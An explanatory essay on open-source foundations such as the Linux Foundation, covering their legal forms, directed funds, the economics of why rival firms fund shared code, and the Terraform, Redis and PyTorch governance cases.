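# Open-source foundations as lasting collaborations among competing technology firms

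## What an open-source foundation is

An open-source foundation is a non-profit body that holds the assets of open-source software projects, raises money for them and sets rules for working on them together. The Apache Software Foundation, the Eclipse Foundation and the Linux Foundation are among the best-known examples. Technology companies supply much of the money, and many of them compete with one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are rivals in cloud computing, but all three pay dues to the Linux Foundation, which looks after software that runs in their data centres. Such arrangements have lasted for more than twenty years. In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a similar-looking group for artificial intelligence. The older foundations are the best available evidence of what rival firms will keep doing together.

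### Licences, maintainers and forks

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read and a machine can translate into a working program. Most commercial vendors sell the program but keep the source code private. Under an open-source licence, the copyright holder publishes the source code and lets anyone run the program for any purpose, study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on changed versions. Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement in the 1980s, defined these four freedoms and wrote the GPL, a licence that grants them. Linus Torvalds chose the GPL for Linux, the operating system he had begun as a student in Helsinki in 1991. In the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), board chair Nithya Ruff names the licence as one major factor in the rise of open source.

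Some open-source licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes on the same terms, while others, such as the Apache licence, let a company keep its changes private. Neither licence lets an author choose who may use the code, so AMD can use any code that Intel contributes to Linux.

Anyone may change their own copy of a project's code, but changes to the official version need the approval of a maintainer, who reviews contributors' proposals and either merges or rejects them. Maintaining a big project is usually a paid job, though many people picture maintainers as hobbyists. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), who led IBM's Linux initiative from 2000, writes in *How Does the Linux Foundation Work and What Does it Do?* that most, if not all, of the key maintainers of the foundation's largest projects are full-time employees of member companies. Smaller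 projects can depend on volunteers, and Ruff warns that volunteers, some without security training, maintain critical parts of the supply chain.

Anyone who dislikes where the maintainers are taking a project can fork it, which means copying it and developing the copy independently. Several large financial institutions did this in 2025 to create Fluxnova, a program for automating office workflows. The Linux Foundation describes it as the first time major financial institutions had used their right to fork to set up an openly governed framework of this kind. A fork gets all of the code but not the project's name, web address, accounts or people, and a well-known name is valuable to a company that sells products built on the software. Much of a foundation's role is to own the name, web address and accounts.

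"Open" has a looser meaning for AI models. A language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers so that others can download the model, run it and train it further. The training data usually stays private, and often the training code does too. Someone with the source code of Linux can find the line responsible for a fault, change it and rebuild the system, whereas someone with a model's weights has the finished model without the data and, often, the code used to make it. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, made this point at a conference in June 2026, in slides that marked every layer of AI technology as open except data. "Open weights without open data is half a movement," wrote Zemlin (2026), in *Sometimes you eat the bear. Sometimes the bear eats you*. He was advocating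 a consortium to share data, but the gap he described does exist.

It also affects who can maintain a model. Outsiders can send a maintainer corrections to code, and a project grows out of thousands of them, but there is no equally simple way to contribute corrections to a model's weights. In the foundation's annual report, Zemlin names four components of a typical AI system: PyTorch (software for training models), the models, and Ray and Kubernetes (both for spreading work over many machines). All except the models are Linux Foundation projects.

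### What a foundation does

Starting an open-source project is free and takes a few minutes. Running one becomes harder when a company wants to give it money, or when two companies want to be sure that a third does not own its name. Someone then has to set up a legal entity, open a bank account, run a payroll, send invoices and register as a supplier with each donor's procurement department. A foundation does this work for many projects at once. Perlow (2020), in *The Linux Foundation*, an article for the foundation's own website, lists these tasks as burdens that maintainers never anticipated and would rather not take on.

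An open-source foundation's first function is to own a project's assets. Perlow counted over 700 registered internet domains, over 700 trademark registrations and applications, and over 3,400 code repositories across the Linux Foundation's project communities by February 2020. He also counted more than 12,000 signed contributor agreements, in which an organisation sets out the terms on which a project may use its code. The foundation holds core assets such as names and domains so that no company can take them away from the people who work on the project.

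A foundation also collects dues and employs staff, including neutral engineers who prepare new releases of the software. It runs meetings (the Linux Foundation held 229 events in 2025) and handles legal matters. Its standard documents include an antitrust policy, which competitors need to meet regularly and discuss technology. Its legal work also includes defence against firms that own patents but make no products, and earn their money by suing companies that do.

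Foundations mostly do not write the software. In a 2023 speech that Wladawsky-Berger recounts, Zemlin called the Linux Foundation "the janitors of open source" and said that it employs almost none of the roughly 600,000 developers it deals with.

### Charities and trade associations

American foundations come in two main legal forms, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. It must serve the public, donors can deduct their gifts, and the law limits its lobbying. It must usually also draw around a third of its support from the general public, which is awkward for a body that a dozen large companies would be willing to fund on their own. A 501(c)(6) organisation is a business league, the category that covers chambers of commerce. It advances the common interests of an industry and can lobby more freely. Payments to it are not charitable gifts, but they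 may be deductible as business expenses, according to the Linux Foundation's fundraising page *Invest in the open source your business depends on*.

The Apache Software Foundation, founded in 1999 around a popular web server, is a charity. IBM released the Eclipse programming tools as open source in 2001, and in 2004 the consortium around them became the Eclipse Foundation, a 501(c)(6) body rather than a charity. The Linux Foundation is also a 501(c)(6) body. Under its bylaws (2024), it is an Oregon "nonprofit mutual benefit corporation" whose purposes are to "support, promote, protect and standardize" Linux and other open-source technologies. FOSSFoundation.info, a directory of open-source foundations, also lists charities and other corporations associated with the Linux Foundation.

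Foundations that differ in legal form also tend to differ in who governs them. Apache's members are individuals, whom the existing members admit for the work they have done. Companies can sponsor Apache and employ its members, but they have no vote. At Eclipse, companies can be members. They pay according to their level of membership, and the leading ones have directors on the board. The Linux Foundation is similar to Eclipse in this respect. Sponsor-run foundations like these two matter more for understanding how rivals cooperate, because the rival firms take part in governance directly rather than only employing some of the programmers.

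### The Linux Foundation

Linux was free and good, but it was no company's product, so companies that wanted to sell machines running it had no one to deal with. In 2000 a consortium including IBM, HP and Intel founded Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), a non-profit, to support work on Linux and promote its use in large organisations. The Free Standards Group, a body of about the same age, maintained a specification meant to keep the many versions of Linux compatible with each other. The two worked closely together, and a version of Linux had to meet the Free Standards Group's specification before it could register under OSDL's specification for telephone networks. LinuxDevices' *Top Linux foundations merge* (2007) pointed out that in another sense they had long been rivals.

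Open Source Development Labs and the Free Standards Group agreed to merge in January 2007. *Linux Foundation Formed With Backing From HP, IBM, Intel* (Babcock, 2007) reports that many of the same companies were paying for both, and that the merged body would employ Torvalds. The founding members at the highest level were Fujitsu, Hitachi, HP, IBM, Intel, NEC, Novell and Oracle (Linux Foundation, 2007), several of which competed to sell servers. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Intel, NEC and Oracle still had people on the board at the end of 2025, alongside newer arrivals such as Google, Huawei, Meta and OpenAI.

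Until about 2010 the Linux Foundation hosted roughly a dozen projects, all related to Linux. It then began to offer the same services to other software, and hosted about 230 project communities in February 2020, around 1,000 projects in mid-2024 and nearly 1,500 by the end of 2025. For 2025 it forecast spending of $284.8 million, of which only $8.4 million, about 3 per cent, was for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It forecast revenue of $311.3 million, including $133.3 million from membership fees and donations. The rest came mostly from events, training and services to projects.

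Growth has continued through 2026. The OpenInfra Foundation, once independent, is now part of the Linux Foundation. In February, Zemlin told a members' meeting that about three new members had been joining each day, according to All Things Open's *Open source is critical infrastructure, not just a development model* (2026). In its November newsletter, the Linux Foundation (2026) counted 231 projects in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes. The Agentic AI Foundation, for software that lets AI systems use tools and carry out tasks, had 10 projects and more than 300 members within its first year.

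### Directed funds

Many bodies with "Foundation" in their names, including the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation, are part of the Linux Foundation. They are usually set up as directed funds, each of which is a budget inside the Linux Foundation with its own members, charter and governing board. Examples include the PyTorch Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), through which companies share security work.

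The charter of the eBPF Foundation (2024), which supports a technology for running small programs safely inside the Linux kernel, is typical. The foundation's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for the community and its technical projects. A governing board manages it, with guidance from the Linux Foundation where the Linux Foundation's tax-exempt status requires it.

An open-source project can belong to a different legal entity from the fund that pays for it. One example is KernelCI, which automatically tests new versions of the Linux kernel. Under the Linux Foundation's *The KernelCI Initiative Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (2018), companies join a fund within the Linux Foundation that pays for the work, while the technical project is a separate "series" of a Delaware company called LF Projects, LLC. A series is a compartment within one company, so hundreds of projects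 can each have their own series without being incorporated separately.

Anyone joining a fund must normally join the Linux Foundation too, a condition that also appears in the Linux Foundation's *The OpenSearch Software Foundation Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. Large firms end up with many memberships. When Amazon Web Services moved up to the Linux Foundation's top membership level in October 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) said the company was already a member of 25 Linux Foundation projects and foundations. Separate funds appeal to firms because a company that depends on search software and has no interest in drones can pay for work on search without paying for work on drones.

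### Lobby groups, standards bodies and joint ventures

Foundations overlap with some of the other ways companies act together. Lobby groups, for example, try to change laws, and the Linux Foundation does a little of this. In 2025 its board set up a committee on policy, security and AI, and the foundation filed comments against proposed American rules that would have made weak patents harder to challenge. Policy work is a small part of its spending, though. Support for projects took $181.9 million of the 2025 budget, and the published breakdown has no line for policy.

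Foundations are much harder to distinguish from standards bodies. A standards body publishes documents that describe how products must behave to work together, and each company builds its own product to match, whereas a foundation publishes working code. The GraphQL Foundation does both. GraphQL is a language that apps use to request exactly the data they need from a server, and it consists of a written specification and software that implements it. Under the Linux Foundation's *Foundation Participation Agreement* (2022) for GraphQL, a single directed fund supports an open-source code project and a specification project, and every participant must join the specification project. This requirement is probably there because of patents, since a specification is of little use to outsiders if one of the firms that drafted it can later charge them for following it.

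The GraphQL Foundation is both an open-source foundation and a standards body. This combination is not unusual. The Free Standards Group had the right to submit specifications as international standards, and when it merged with OSDL, *Liaison Report* (Stoughton, 2007) told the international committee concerned to treat the merger as a change of name. By the Linux Foundation's classification, 17 per cent of its projects in 2025 were standards or specifications.

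An open-source foundation differs sharply from a research joint venture, in which several companies pool money and engineers to work on a common problem in return for access to the results. A contract specifies who owns those results. Usually the partners do, and they decide whether to license them to outsiders and at what price.

Under the Linux Foundation bylaws, a member has no right or interest in the foundation's property, apart from rights it keeps in work it contributed. A member that resigns gets no refund for the rest of the year. If the foundation dissolves, its remaining assets go to other organisations that further its purposes, whereas partners in a venture would normally expect to divide the assets among themselves. Some services are for members only, including tools for defending against patent suits. But the code is public, and a company that has paid nothing receives it on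 the same day and under the same licence as the company that paid for most of it.

The Linux Foundation had 2,126 members in 2025, and 21,624 organisations contributed to its projects. Even if every member contributed, about nine in ten of the contributing organisations were not members. Neither figure includes companies that use the software without contributing code or money. There is no full count of these companies because they don't need permission to use it.

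## Why a firm pays for code its rivals can use

Economists expect people to spend too little on something that everyone can use for free, because each would rather let someone else pay for it. Lerner and Tirole (2002) wrote in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that the behaviour of programmers and companies in open-source projects is "initially startling" to an economist.

The usual explanation has three premises. The code is non-differentiating, meaning a firm needs it but does not win customers by having it. Each firm spends less on maintaining a shared version than it would on maintaining its own. And a firm that contributes gets something it would not get by free riding, which is using the code without contributing to its cost.

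If code gives no firm an edge and costs little to share, a firm should want a shared version to exist, but it could still let its rivals pay for that version and then download it. It will pay only if this free riding has disadvantages of its own.

### Five firms and one component

Suppose five firms need the same component, such as a program that spreads work across the machines in a data centre. A firm that builds and maintains its own version spends $10 million a year. A shared version costs more, $12 million a year, because it has to suit all five firms, but each firm's share is $2.4 million.

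A firm could also use the shared version without contributing. Suppose this costs it $3 million a year. Part of that goes on private patches, changes the firm makes to its own copy and has to reapply whenever a new version comes out. The rest is business it loses because the shared version lacks features that its customers want and nobody else had a reason to add. The firm would be $600,000 a year worse off than if it contributed, so it contributes.

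If the firm's own version does something its rivals' versions can't, and publishing the code would cost it $5 million a year in lost advantage, the cost of contributing rises to $7.4 million.

| Annual cost to one firm ($ million) | Sharing costs no advantage | Sharing costs $5 million in lost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 10 | 10 |
| Contribute to the shared version | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Free ride on the shared version | 3 | 3 |

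The firm keeps its code private because using the other firms' version without contributing is cheaper than contributing, which is in turn cheaper than working alone. If all five firms reason like this, there is no shared version, and each pays $10 million for a component that would have cost it $7.4 million, including the lost advantage, if they had all shared.

Free riding is the better choice whenever the lost advantage exceeds $600,000, far less than $5 million, even though all five firms would gain from sharing as long as each lost less than $7.6 million. The number of contributors also matters, because if only four firms contributed, each would have to pay $3 million, the same as the cost of free riding.

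These figures are invented. For real firms there is some evidence, of mixed quality, about how large the corresponding costs and gains are.

### Which code is non-differentiating

Riehle (2010), in *The Economic Case for Open Source Foundations*, gives the example of desktop software for Unix and Linux in the late 1990s. Several windowing systems, the programs that draw windows and menus on a screen, were competing, and applications written for one did not fit the others. Because Unix had already lost the desktop market to Microsoft Windows, a better desktop would not have won many customers for Red Hat, SUSE, IBM or HP, and any good-enough one would do. They stopped competing on desktops and supported common ones, GNOME and KDE, each with its own foundation.

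It was an easy case because the firms were giving up code that had no prospect of making them money. Usually the same code matters more to one firm than to another. An operating system was an expense for a company that sold business applications, but it was Microsoft's main product. A start-up whose only product is a database can't treat databases as non-differentiating, even if many larger companies would like to.

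Firms outside the software industry have less trouble paying for code their rivals can use. The banks that created Fluxnova don't sell workflow software. Logistics companies such as Dachser and DB Schenker belong to the Open Logistics Foundation, which develops software for its members' internal use. A customer choosing between these companies is unlikely to ask about the software.

Software vendors have to divide their products into a part they share and a part they sell. *Why do companies create and how do they succeed with a vendor-led...* (Yenişen Yavuz, Riehle and Mehrotra, 2025) examines how vendors do this in LF Edge, a directed fund within the Linux Foundation. Its projects are for edge computing, which processes data on or near devices such as cameras and factory machines instead of in a distant data centre. An engineer from Aveva, an industrial software company, told the researchers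 that firms "do not always open-source everything" and collaborate on generic features that everyone can use. Each firm then builds proprietary components on top. Earlier research reviewed in the paper recommends designing software in separate modules from the start, so that a firm can contribute the commodity parts without exposing the rest.

However, firms can misjudge which code is safe to share. A feature that seemed generic may turn out to be the one customers care about, and a firm cannot recall code it has published under an open-source licence. It may also be giving away patent rights. Riehle notes that foundations typically require contributors to grant every user a perpetual, royalty-free right to any patents the contributed code uses. In the five-firm example, a small mistake is enough to make contributing a bad decision. I expect cautious firms to share only code they are sure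 is generic, and much of what foundations host is generic.

### What sharing saves

Riehle calls shared development cost the original and best-known reason for supporting a foundation. The executive director of LF Edge gave Yenişen Yavuz and her colleagues a version of the foundation's pitch to companies: "you're working on a product that you're not paying for." The director's example was a project with 400 engineers, of whom a company might supply three or four, or perhaps ten, while the rest come from outside.

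This overstates the saving, because the 400 engineers work on what all the participants want, and no single company would have hired that many to build it. The right comparison is with the cost of the smaller program the company would have built for itself. The example therefore compares a share of $2.4 million with the $10 million cost of working alone, rather than with the $12 million cost of the shared version.

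Working together also takes time. The technical council of LF Edge kept 35 sets of minutes for 2019, about 40,000 words in total. Its members had to agree on which projects to admit, how to judge a project's maturity and what to do when projects overlapped.

The saving disappears if the firms don't need the same thing. A founding member from Zededa, a start-up, said that members' interests at LF Edge "didn't really overlap enough to create a common collaborative environment". Edge computing ranges from retail to autonomous vehicles, and firms mostly worked on their own projects under a common name. The council responded by setting up a group to look for shared interests and building demonstrations that linked two or more projects. A separate attempt to bring in end users began in 2020 but did not last.

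An existing foundation can reduce these costs. IBM's representative said that LF Edge had borrowed procedures freely from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and learned from its mistakes. Borrowed procedures help with administration, but they can't make five firms want the same software. Firms also have no good way to calculate in advance how much to put in. Riehle admitted in 2010 that economists lacked models for this.

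### Making money on something else

Riehle's case is mostly about complementary products, which customers buy to use together, and less about saving money on development. For instance, a business application needs an operating system, and the customer pays for both from one budget.

Suppose a customer has $100,000 to spend on an accounting system and the operating system it runs on. If the operating system costs $40,000, the accounting vendor can charge at most $60,000. If the customer uses Linux instead and pays $10,000 for support, the vendor can charge up to $90,000. The customer spends no more than before, and the $30,000 that used to go to the operating system's owner now goes to the accounting vendor.

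The vendor can also reach poorer customers. Suppose it must charge $20,000 to cover its own costs. With the proprietary operating system, it can't sell to anyone with less than $60,000 for the pair, but with Linux the minimum falls to $30,000. Riehle describes the vendor's spending on the open-source component as a subsidy, paid for by the extra profit on its own product.

He also describes a slower effect. As more vendors write applications for an open platform, more customers adopt it, and each becomes a possible buyer of everything that runs on it. A firm cannot sell its product to customers who refuse to install the platform the product runs on.

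IBM is Riehle's main example. Its own operating system, OS/2, was losing to Windows, so IBM backed Linux, which gave customers an alternative and helped limit Microsoft's licence fees. Hardware buyers have done something similar. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* discusses the Open Compute Project, which Facebook launched in 2011 to create open substitutes for hardware designs it had been buying from suppliers. Because Facebook sold advertising, it gained more from cheaper servers than from exclusive ones.

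This argument has two problems as an explanation of why firms pay. First, the accounting vendor may not keep the $30,000. If several vendors sell similar systems, competition will force them to pass some of it on to customers. Second, rival vendors benefit just as much from a cheap operating system, even if they contributed nothing to it. In 2002, Lerner and Tirole expected companies that sell complements to subsidise open-source projects, but only to a limited extent, because much of the benefit would go to others.

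A big enough firm may pay even if its rivals don't. If one of the five firms stood to earn an extra $20 million a year from products that run on the component, it could sensibly pay the whole $12 million itself. This probably explains why some of the largest sponsors pay, and it doesn't require any cooperation. It doesn't explain why a firm that would earn only an extra $1 million would contribute.

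Many firms appear to do less for open source than their dependence on it would justify. The Linux Foundation concluded from its annual survey that organisations run critical systems on open-source software but systematically underinvest in security practices, governance and community engagement (*The State of Global Open Source 2025*, executive summary). Some of that underinvestment is neglect of their own internal practices rather than free riding in the strict sense, and the foundation itself depends on companies investing more. Still, the finding is roughly what Lerner and Tirole would have predicted.

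### What free riders miss

In 2003 Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh proposed the private-collective model as an explanation. Economists at the time had two standard accounts of why anyone innovates. In the private investment account, a firm pays for research and uses patents, copyright or secrecy to keep the results for itself. In the collective action account, people create a good for everyone and need an extra reward or penalty to stop them from leaving the work to others. Open-source contributors spend their own money, as private investors do, but give the results away.

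Von Hippel and von Krogh argued that contributors get private rewards that people who only download the code do not. Contributors learn from the work, enjoy it, feel some ownership of the project and end up with software that suits their own needs. If those rewards are worth more than the cost of contributing, it makes sense to contribute even when others use the code without doing so. The model also requires that publishing the code does the contributor little harm, so it works best for code that does not set a firm's products apart from its rivals'.

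Enjoyment is a better explanation for people than for companies. A company has more to gain from avoiding private patches. Suppose a firm finds a fault in Linux that affects its machines and fixes it in its own copy. A few months later, the maintainers release a new version with the surrounding code rewritten. The fix no longer fits, so an engineer has to adapt and retest it. This happens at every release, and if the firm puts off the work, it goes without the latest security fixes. If the maintainers accept the fix into the official version, every future release includes it, and other contributors have to account for it when they change the surrounding code.

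How much a firm saves on maintaining patches by contributing them back depends on how much of the code it modifies. In the survey for the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, 68 per cent of organisations used open-source components without modification, and about 49 per cent contributed their changes back. The answers overlap, presumably because an organisation can modify some components and leave others alone. A firm that modifies nothing has no patches to maintain, so it loses nothing in this respect by free riding.

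The wish to avoid maintaining private patches also explains contributions of code better than contributions of money, since anyone can send a fix to a maintainer without joining a foundation. In the same survey, 47 per cent of organisations submitted fixes or patches, while 32 per cent made financial contributions such as sponsoring events or joining foundations.

Contributors also have more influence over a project's direction. Riehle argues that a strong position in a project gives a firm a considerable advantage over competitors who arrive later. The executive director of LF Edge said that a leader gets "75% more value" in influencing the market, and cited Kubernetes. The director gave no source for the number, which sounds like part of a sales pitch.

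Contributing to a project gives a firm more influence over its direction than a free rider has, but no advantage over rivals that contribute equally. A firm that forces its own agenda on a project, or floods it with staff, tends to provoke resistance from everyone else. A firm that starts a project often has to give up control before rivals will join.

The best evidence for a private reward concerns skill. Frank Nagle, then at the University of Southern California, ran two studies on this and summarised them in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*. For the earlier one, he used data on the technology at more than 1,500 American companies between 2000 and 2009. By his estimate, as ITWeb reported it, each 1 per cent increase in the use of free open-source software could bring a company an additional $100,000 in profit. Companies that produced information technology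 or used it heavily became more productive as soon as they used more of this software. Other companies saw no gain in the year of adoption and only small gains later. Firms seem to need some expertise to benefit from free software.

In *Learning by Contributing*, Nagle (2018) then asked whether contributing builds that expertise. He matched a subset of the same companies to the Linux Foundation's records of who had contributed code to Linux. Contributors got up to 100 per cent more productive value from using open-source software than free riders did.

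Nagle's explanation is that contributors submit code to people who know the software better and learn from their feedback. The gain came mainly from writing code and much less from approving others' code. This supports the explanation, because senior developers, who have less left to learn, usually do the approving.

Companies with excellent engineers might both contribute more and get more out of the software, even if contributing taught them nothing. Nagle tried to account for this by comparing contributors with similar companies that did not contribute, and by following companies over time. Those methods help, but they can't rule out differences that the data do not record. The 100 per cent figure is an upper limit, not an average. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The data cover contributions to only one project and end in 2009.

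Managers seem to agree that open source benefits their firms. In the survey for the Linux Foundation's *The State of Open Source Software in 2025* (2025), 77 per cent of respondents named staff knowledge and skills as a benefit of open source, and 72 per cent believed that engaging in projects made their organisation more competitive. These figures reflect respondents' opinions, and the Linux Foundation wants companies to contribute to open source.

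If Nagle is right, a firm benefits by having its own engineers write code. It would learn very little from only paying dues.

### What firms say about their motives

The LF Edge study is the most detailed account of why vendors join a foundation of this kind. Yenişen Yavuz and her co-authors began with 11 foundations led by software vendors and approached members of five. They chose LF Edge, which 60 companies helped set up in 2019, because four people from it agreed to talk, compared with one each from two other foundations. In the first half of 2023, they interviewed its executive director and representatives of IBM, Aveva and Zededa for about 45 to 60 minutes each. They also read 128 documents, mostly meeting minutes.

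The study lists 18 motives, although its conclusion gives the number as 16. Three concern revenue: selling products built on the shared code, cutting development and maintenance costs, and avoiding dependence on a single supplier. Three more concern competition, namely setting open standards, influencing the market and responding to peer pressure. Ten concern productivity and innovation, including access to talent, feedback from a large community, more secure code and learning from other groups' experience. The last two concern reputation. Solving common problems by working on generic features was the only motive that came up in all four interviews.

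One motive missing from the standard economic argument is peer pressure. Three of the four interviewees said that companies join because their competitors have joined and they are afraid of being left out. The foundation uses this fear by telling hesitant companies which of their rivals are already members. Peer pressure is a weaker reason than the others, since a firm can join out of fear without having any use for the code.

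The other is recognition, which matters most to start-ups. The founding member from Zededa said that large companies in the same foundation are "kind of forced to meet you and get to know you", and that this had made it much easier to do business with some of them later. A start-up gets this recognition through membership and can't get it by downloading the code, so it is a private reward in von Hippel and von Krogh's sense.

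The German Research Foundation, a public funder, paid for the study, and the authors declared no affiliation with LF Edge or the Linux Foundation. The study's weakness is its evidence on motives, which comes almost entirely from the four interviews. Only three of the 128 documents appear as sources for any motive, and six of the 18 motives rest on a single interviewee. All four interviewees held positions in LF Edge or had helped to found it, and none represented a company that had left or had decided not to join. The list is a good guide to what motives exist, but it can't show which matter most.

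Other firms give away their main product. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026) is a survey of 225 founders and leaders of commercial open-source companies, which build businesses around code they publish. Competitors can use the same code, so it can hardly be what sets these companies apart. Asked about their top competitive advantage, 57 per cent of respondents named brand recognition and trust, according to the Linux Foundation's November 2026 announcement. Most of the companies made money in two or more ways.

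The Linux Foundation's research arm produced the survey with Serena Capital, a venture capital firm. The sponsors were Amazon Web Services, Red Hat, Futurewei and two parts of the Linux Foundation itself (the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and LF AI & Data). All of them stand to gain if people believe that giving code away is good business. The survey is also only indirect evidence about foundations, because a company can publish its own product's code without sharing the work with a rival. But it suggests that a firm can profit from code that others are free to copy if customers trust the firm's name.

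The announcement also raises the question of what software is worth when AI can write code almost for free. The five-firm example gives a partial answer. If AI halved every cost in it, contributing would cost a firm $1.2 million and free riding would cost it $1.5 million, so contributing would still be cheaper. But the margin would shrink to $300,000, so giving up a smaller advantage over rivals would be enough to make a firm hold back. If AI reduced only the cost of private patches, free riding would become the cheaper choice once it cost less than $2.4 million. The surveyed companies show no sign yet of a general retreat from open source. Seventy-two per cent said AI had been good for them on balance, and nearly twice as many companies had opened up their core product in response to AI as had closed it.

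## Neutral governance and the founder's loss of control

A company that starts an open-source project usually owns the project's name, employs its maintainers and chooses the licence for its next version. Other firms can build on the project for free, but they take a risk if the founder is also a competitor. The founder may put later versions under a stricter licence, neglect features that only its rivals need, or refuse their changes. Rivals can keep using the versions already published, but without later security fixes.

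Foundations reduce this risk through neutral governance, meaning rules under which no single firm controls a project's name, licence, money or technical decisions. The founder therefore has to give up control of something it paid to build.

### Terraform and Redis

Companies use Terraform to set up cloud servers and networks from a written description. HashiCorp created it and offered paid versions, while other vendors sold competing services based on the free code. On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp announced that future releases would move from the Mozilla Public License, an open-source licence, to the Business Source License, which is not open source. Under the new licence, customers can still run Terraform, but nobody may sell a hosted or embedded version that competes with HashiCorp's paid products. In the announcement, HashiCorp told competing vendors that they could no longer use its future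 releases, bug fixes or security patches.

HashiCorp complained that it invested tens of millions of dollars a year in research and development for its open-source products, while some vendors profited "without providing material contributions back".

HashiCorp could change the licence because every contributor had signed an agreement letting it release their code on any terms it wanted, as *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023) explains. The agreement's introduction had given its purpose as keeping the projects under "Free and Open Source licenses". HashiCorp changed those words to "source code-available licenses" and left the legal terms as they were. The original introduction gave no protection to contributors who had relied on it.

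Within two weeks nearly 100 companies had signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change and threatening to fork Terraform if it refused. HashiCorp kept the change, and on 20 September the Linux Foundation accepted the fork, OpenTofu. Voss's *The Terms You Did Not Sign* lists Spacelift, Harness, Gruntwork, env0 and Scalr as the five founding sponsors. By January 2024 OpenTofu had a version that could directly replace Terraform. In April IBM announced that it intended to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion, so the company was still valuable despite the dispute.

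OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in April 2025 at the Sandbox level, its lowest, according to CNCF's *OpenTofu* page. CNCF's *OpenTofu Day* (2026), which promotes a user event, reports more than 10 million downloads by March 2026. Automated systems can download the same program many times, so the number of users is probably much smaller. The project is still active, and Linuxiac's *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning* (2026) describes a September release with new planning functions.

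Redis is a fast database that many websites use for temporary data. Its maintainers had included engineers from Amazon and Alibaba since 2020, but the company Redis owned the name. In March 2024 the company replaced the permissive BSD licence with a choice of two licences that restrict selling Redis as a cloud service. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork, Valkey, backed by companies including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Oracle. Some of the outside maintainers moved to Valkey. In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence as a third option, but by then its largest cloud competitors no longer needed Redis because they had their own version.

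Dawn Foster and Matt Germonprez studied both cases in *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), along with Elasticsearch, a search program whose fork is OpenSearch. They found that vendors used accusations of free riding to justify changing the rules on their own, and that members rebelled in response and took their work elsewhere. All three cases ended in a fork, so the study can't show how often users accept a new licence.

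A founding company's good intentions also offer little protection if another company buys it. Altair Engineering released OpenRadioss, an engineering simulation program, as open source in 2022. Siemens bought Altair in 2025 and has since closed access to the project, according to Slashdot's *After Siemens Re-Licenses OpenRadioss, Rocky Linux Announces Open-Source Fork* (2026).

### Four tests of neutrality

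A project's neutrality depends on who owns its name, who can change its licence, who chooses its maintainers, and whether other firms can outvote the founder.

Users look for new versions of software under the name they know. HashiCorp kept the Terraform name, so the developers of the OpenTofu fork had to persuade every user to switch. *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?* (Robertson, 2026) compares seven forks by who kept the name, the web domain, the update channel and the right to relicense. If a foundation owns these assets, a founder that wants to leave has to start again under a new name.

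Who can change a project's licence depends partly on who holds the copyright. Tens of thousands of people and companies hold copyright in Linux, and they have not given any organisation the right to relicense their work. Edge concludes that changing the licence is effectively impossible. Relicensing can be slow even when a project wants it. New contributions to LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, have carried the Apache licence since 2019, but *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* (Hall, 2026) reports that moving the older code is still not quite finished.

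Copyright spread among many contributors protects a project less under a permissive licence, because the licence lets anyone add code and release the result on stricter terms. Redis could do this without asking its contributors. Any company could do the same with a permissively licensed project that a foundation hosts, but it could not use the project's name, so the name matters more than the copyright for such projects.

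A foundation could also change a licence. OConnell (2017), in *Cloud Foundry Foundation*, wrote for the Linux Foundation that a trade association's intellectual property "can never be transferred back to a for-profit company". Edge is more cautious, and thinks a charity's duty to the public would probably prevent it from abandoning open source, whereas a trade association might do so if its industry changed enough. He considers this unlikely. The risk is theoretical so far, while companies have changed their licences many times.

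If the maintainers all work for the founder, a rival's contribution can wait for months without anyone breaking a rule. Outside maintainers alone are not enough to make governance neutral. Redis had some, and they could not prevent the new licence.

Whether other firms can outvote the founder depends on how a project allocates votes. At Cloud Foundry, which makes software for running applications in the cloud, a company with more committers had more votes on technical decisions. This rewards companies that contribute work, but a founder that employs most of the committers also has most of the votes.

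OConnell describes a case in which companies chose not to use their votes. In 2016 Cloud Foundry was replacing an old component, and one service provider could not switch until the new one could handle its scale. The other vendors could easily have outvoted the provider and might have gained commercially. Instead they spent six months making the improvements the provider needed, then supported the old component for another six. The example comes from the foundation's own publicity, which is unlikely to include votes that went the other way.

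### PyTorch before and after the transfer

Meta developed PyTorch, software for training AI models, and released it under a permissive licence. In September 2022, Meta announced that it was transferring the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the first governing board.

PyTorch was open source before and after the transfer, so everyone kept the same right to use it. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) calls this a change in control rights without a change in access rights. The charter attached to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, as amended on 1 January 2026, sets out the current division of powers.

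| Test | Under Meta | Under the 2026 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the name? | Meta | The Linux Foundation or its subsidiary LF Projects, LLC |
| Who can change the licence? | Meta | The technical project under its own rules, not the board |
| Who chooses the maintainers? | Meta | The technical project, but four-fifths of the board can remove the lead maintainer |
| Can others outvote the founder? | No | Yes, on matters within the board's powers |

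The charter bars the board from technical management. The board can't change the code's licence, the agreement that contributors sign or the rules for becoming a maintainer. It controls the budget, marketing and general policy, and each representative has one vote. A company and its subsidiaries count as a single member, so Meta can't gain seats by enrolling Instagram. (Firms get their seats through the dues they pay, which is a separate subject.)

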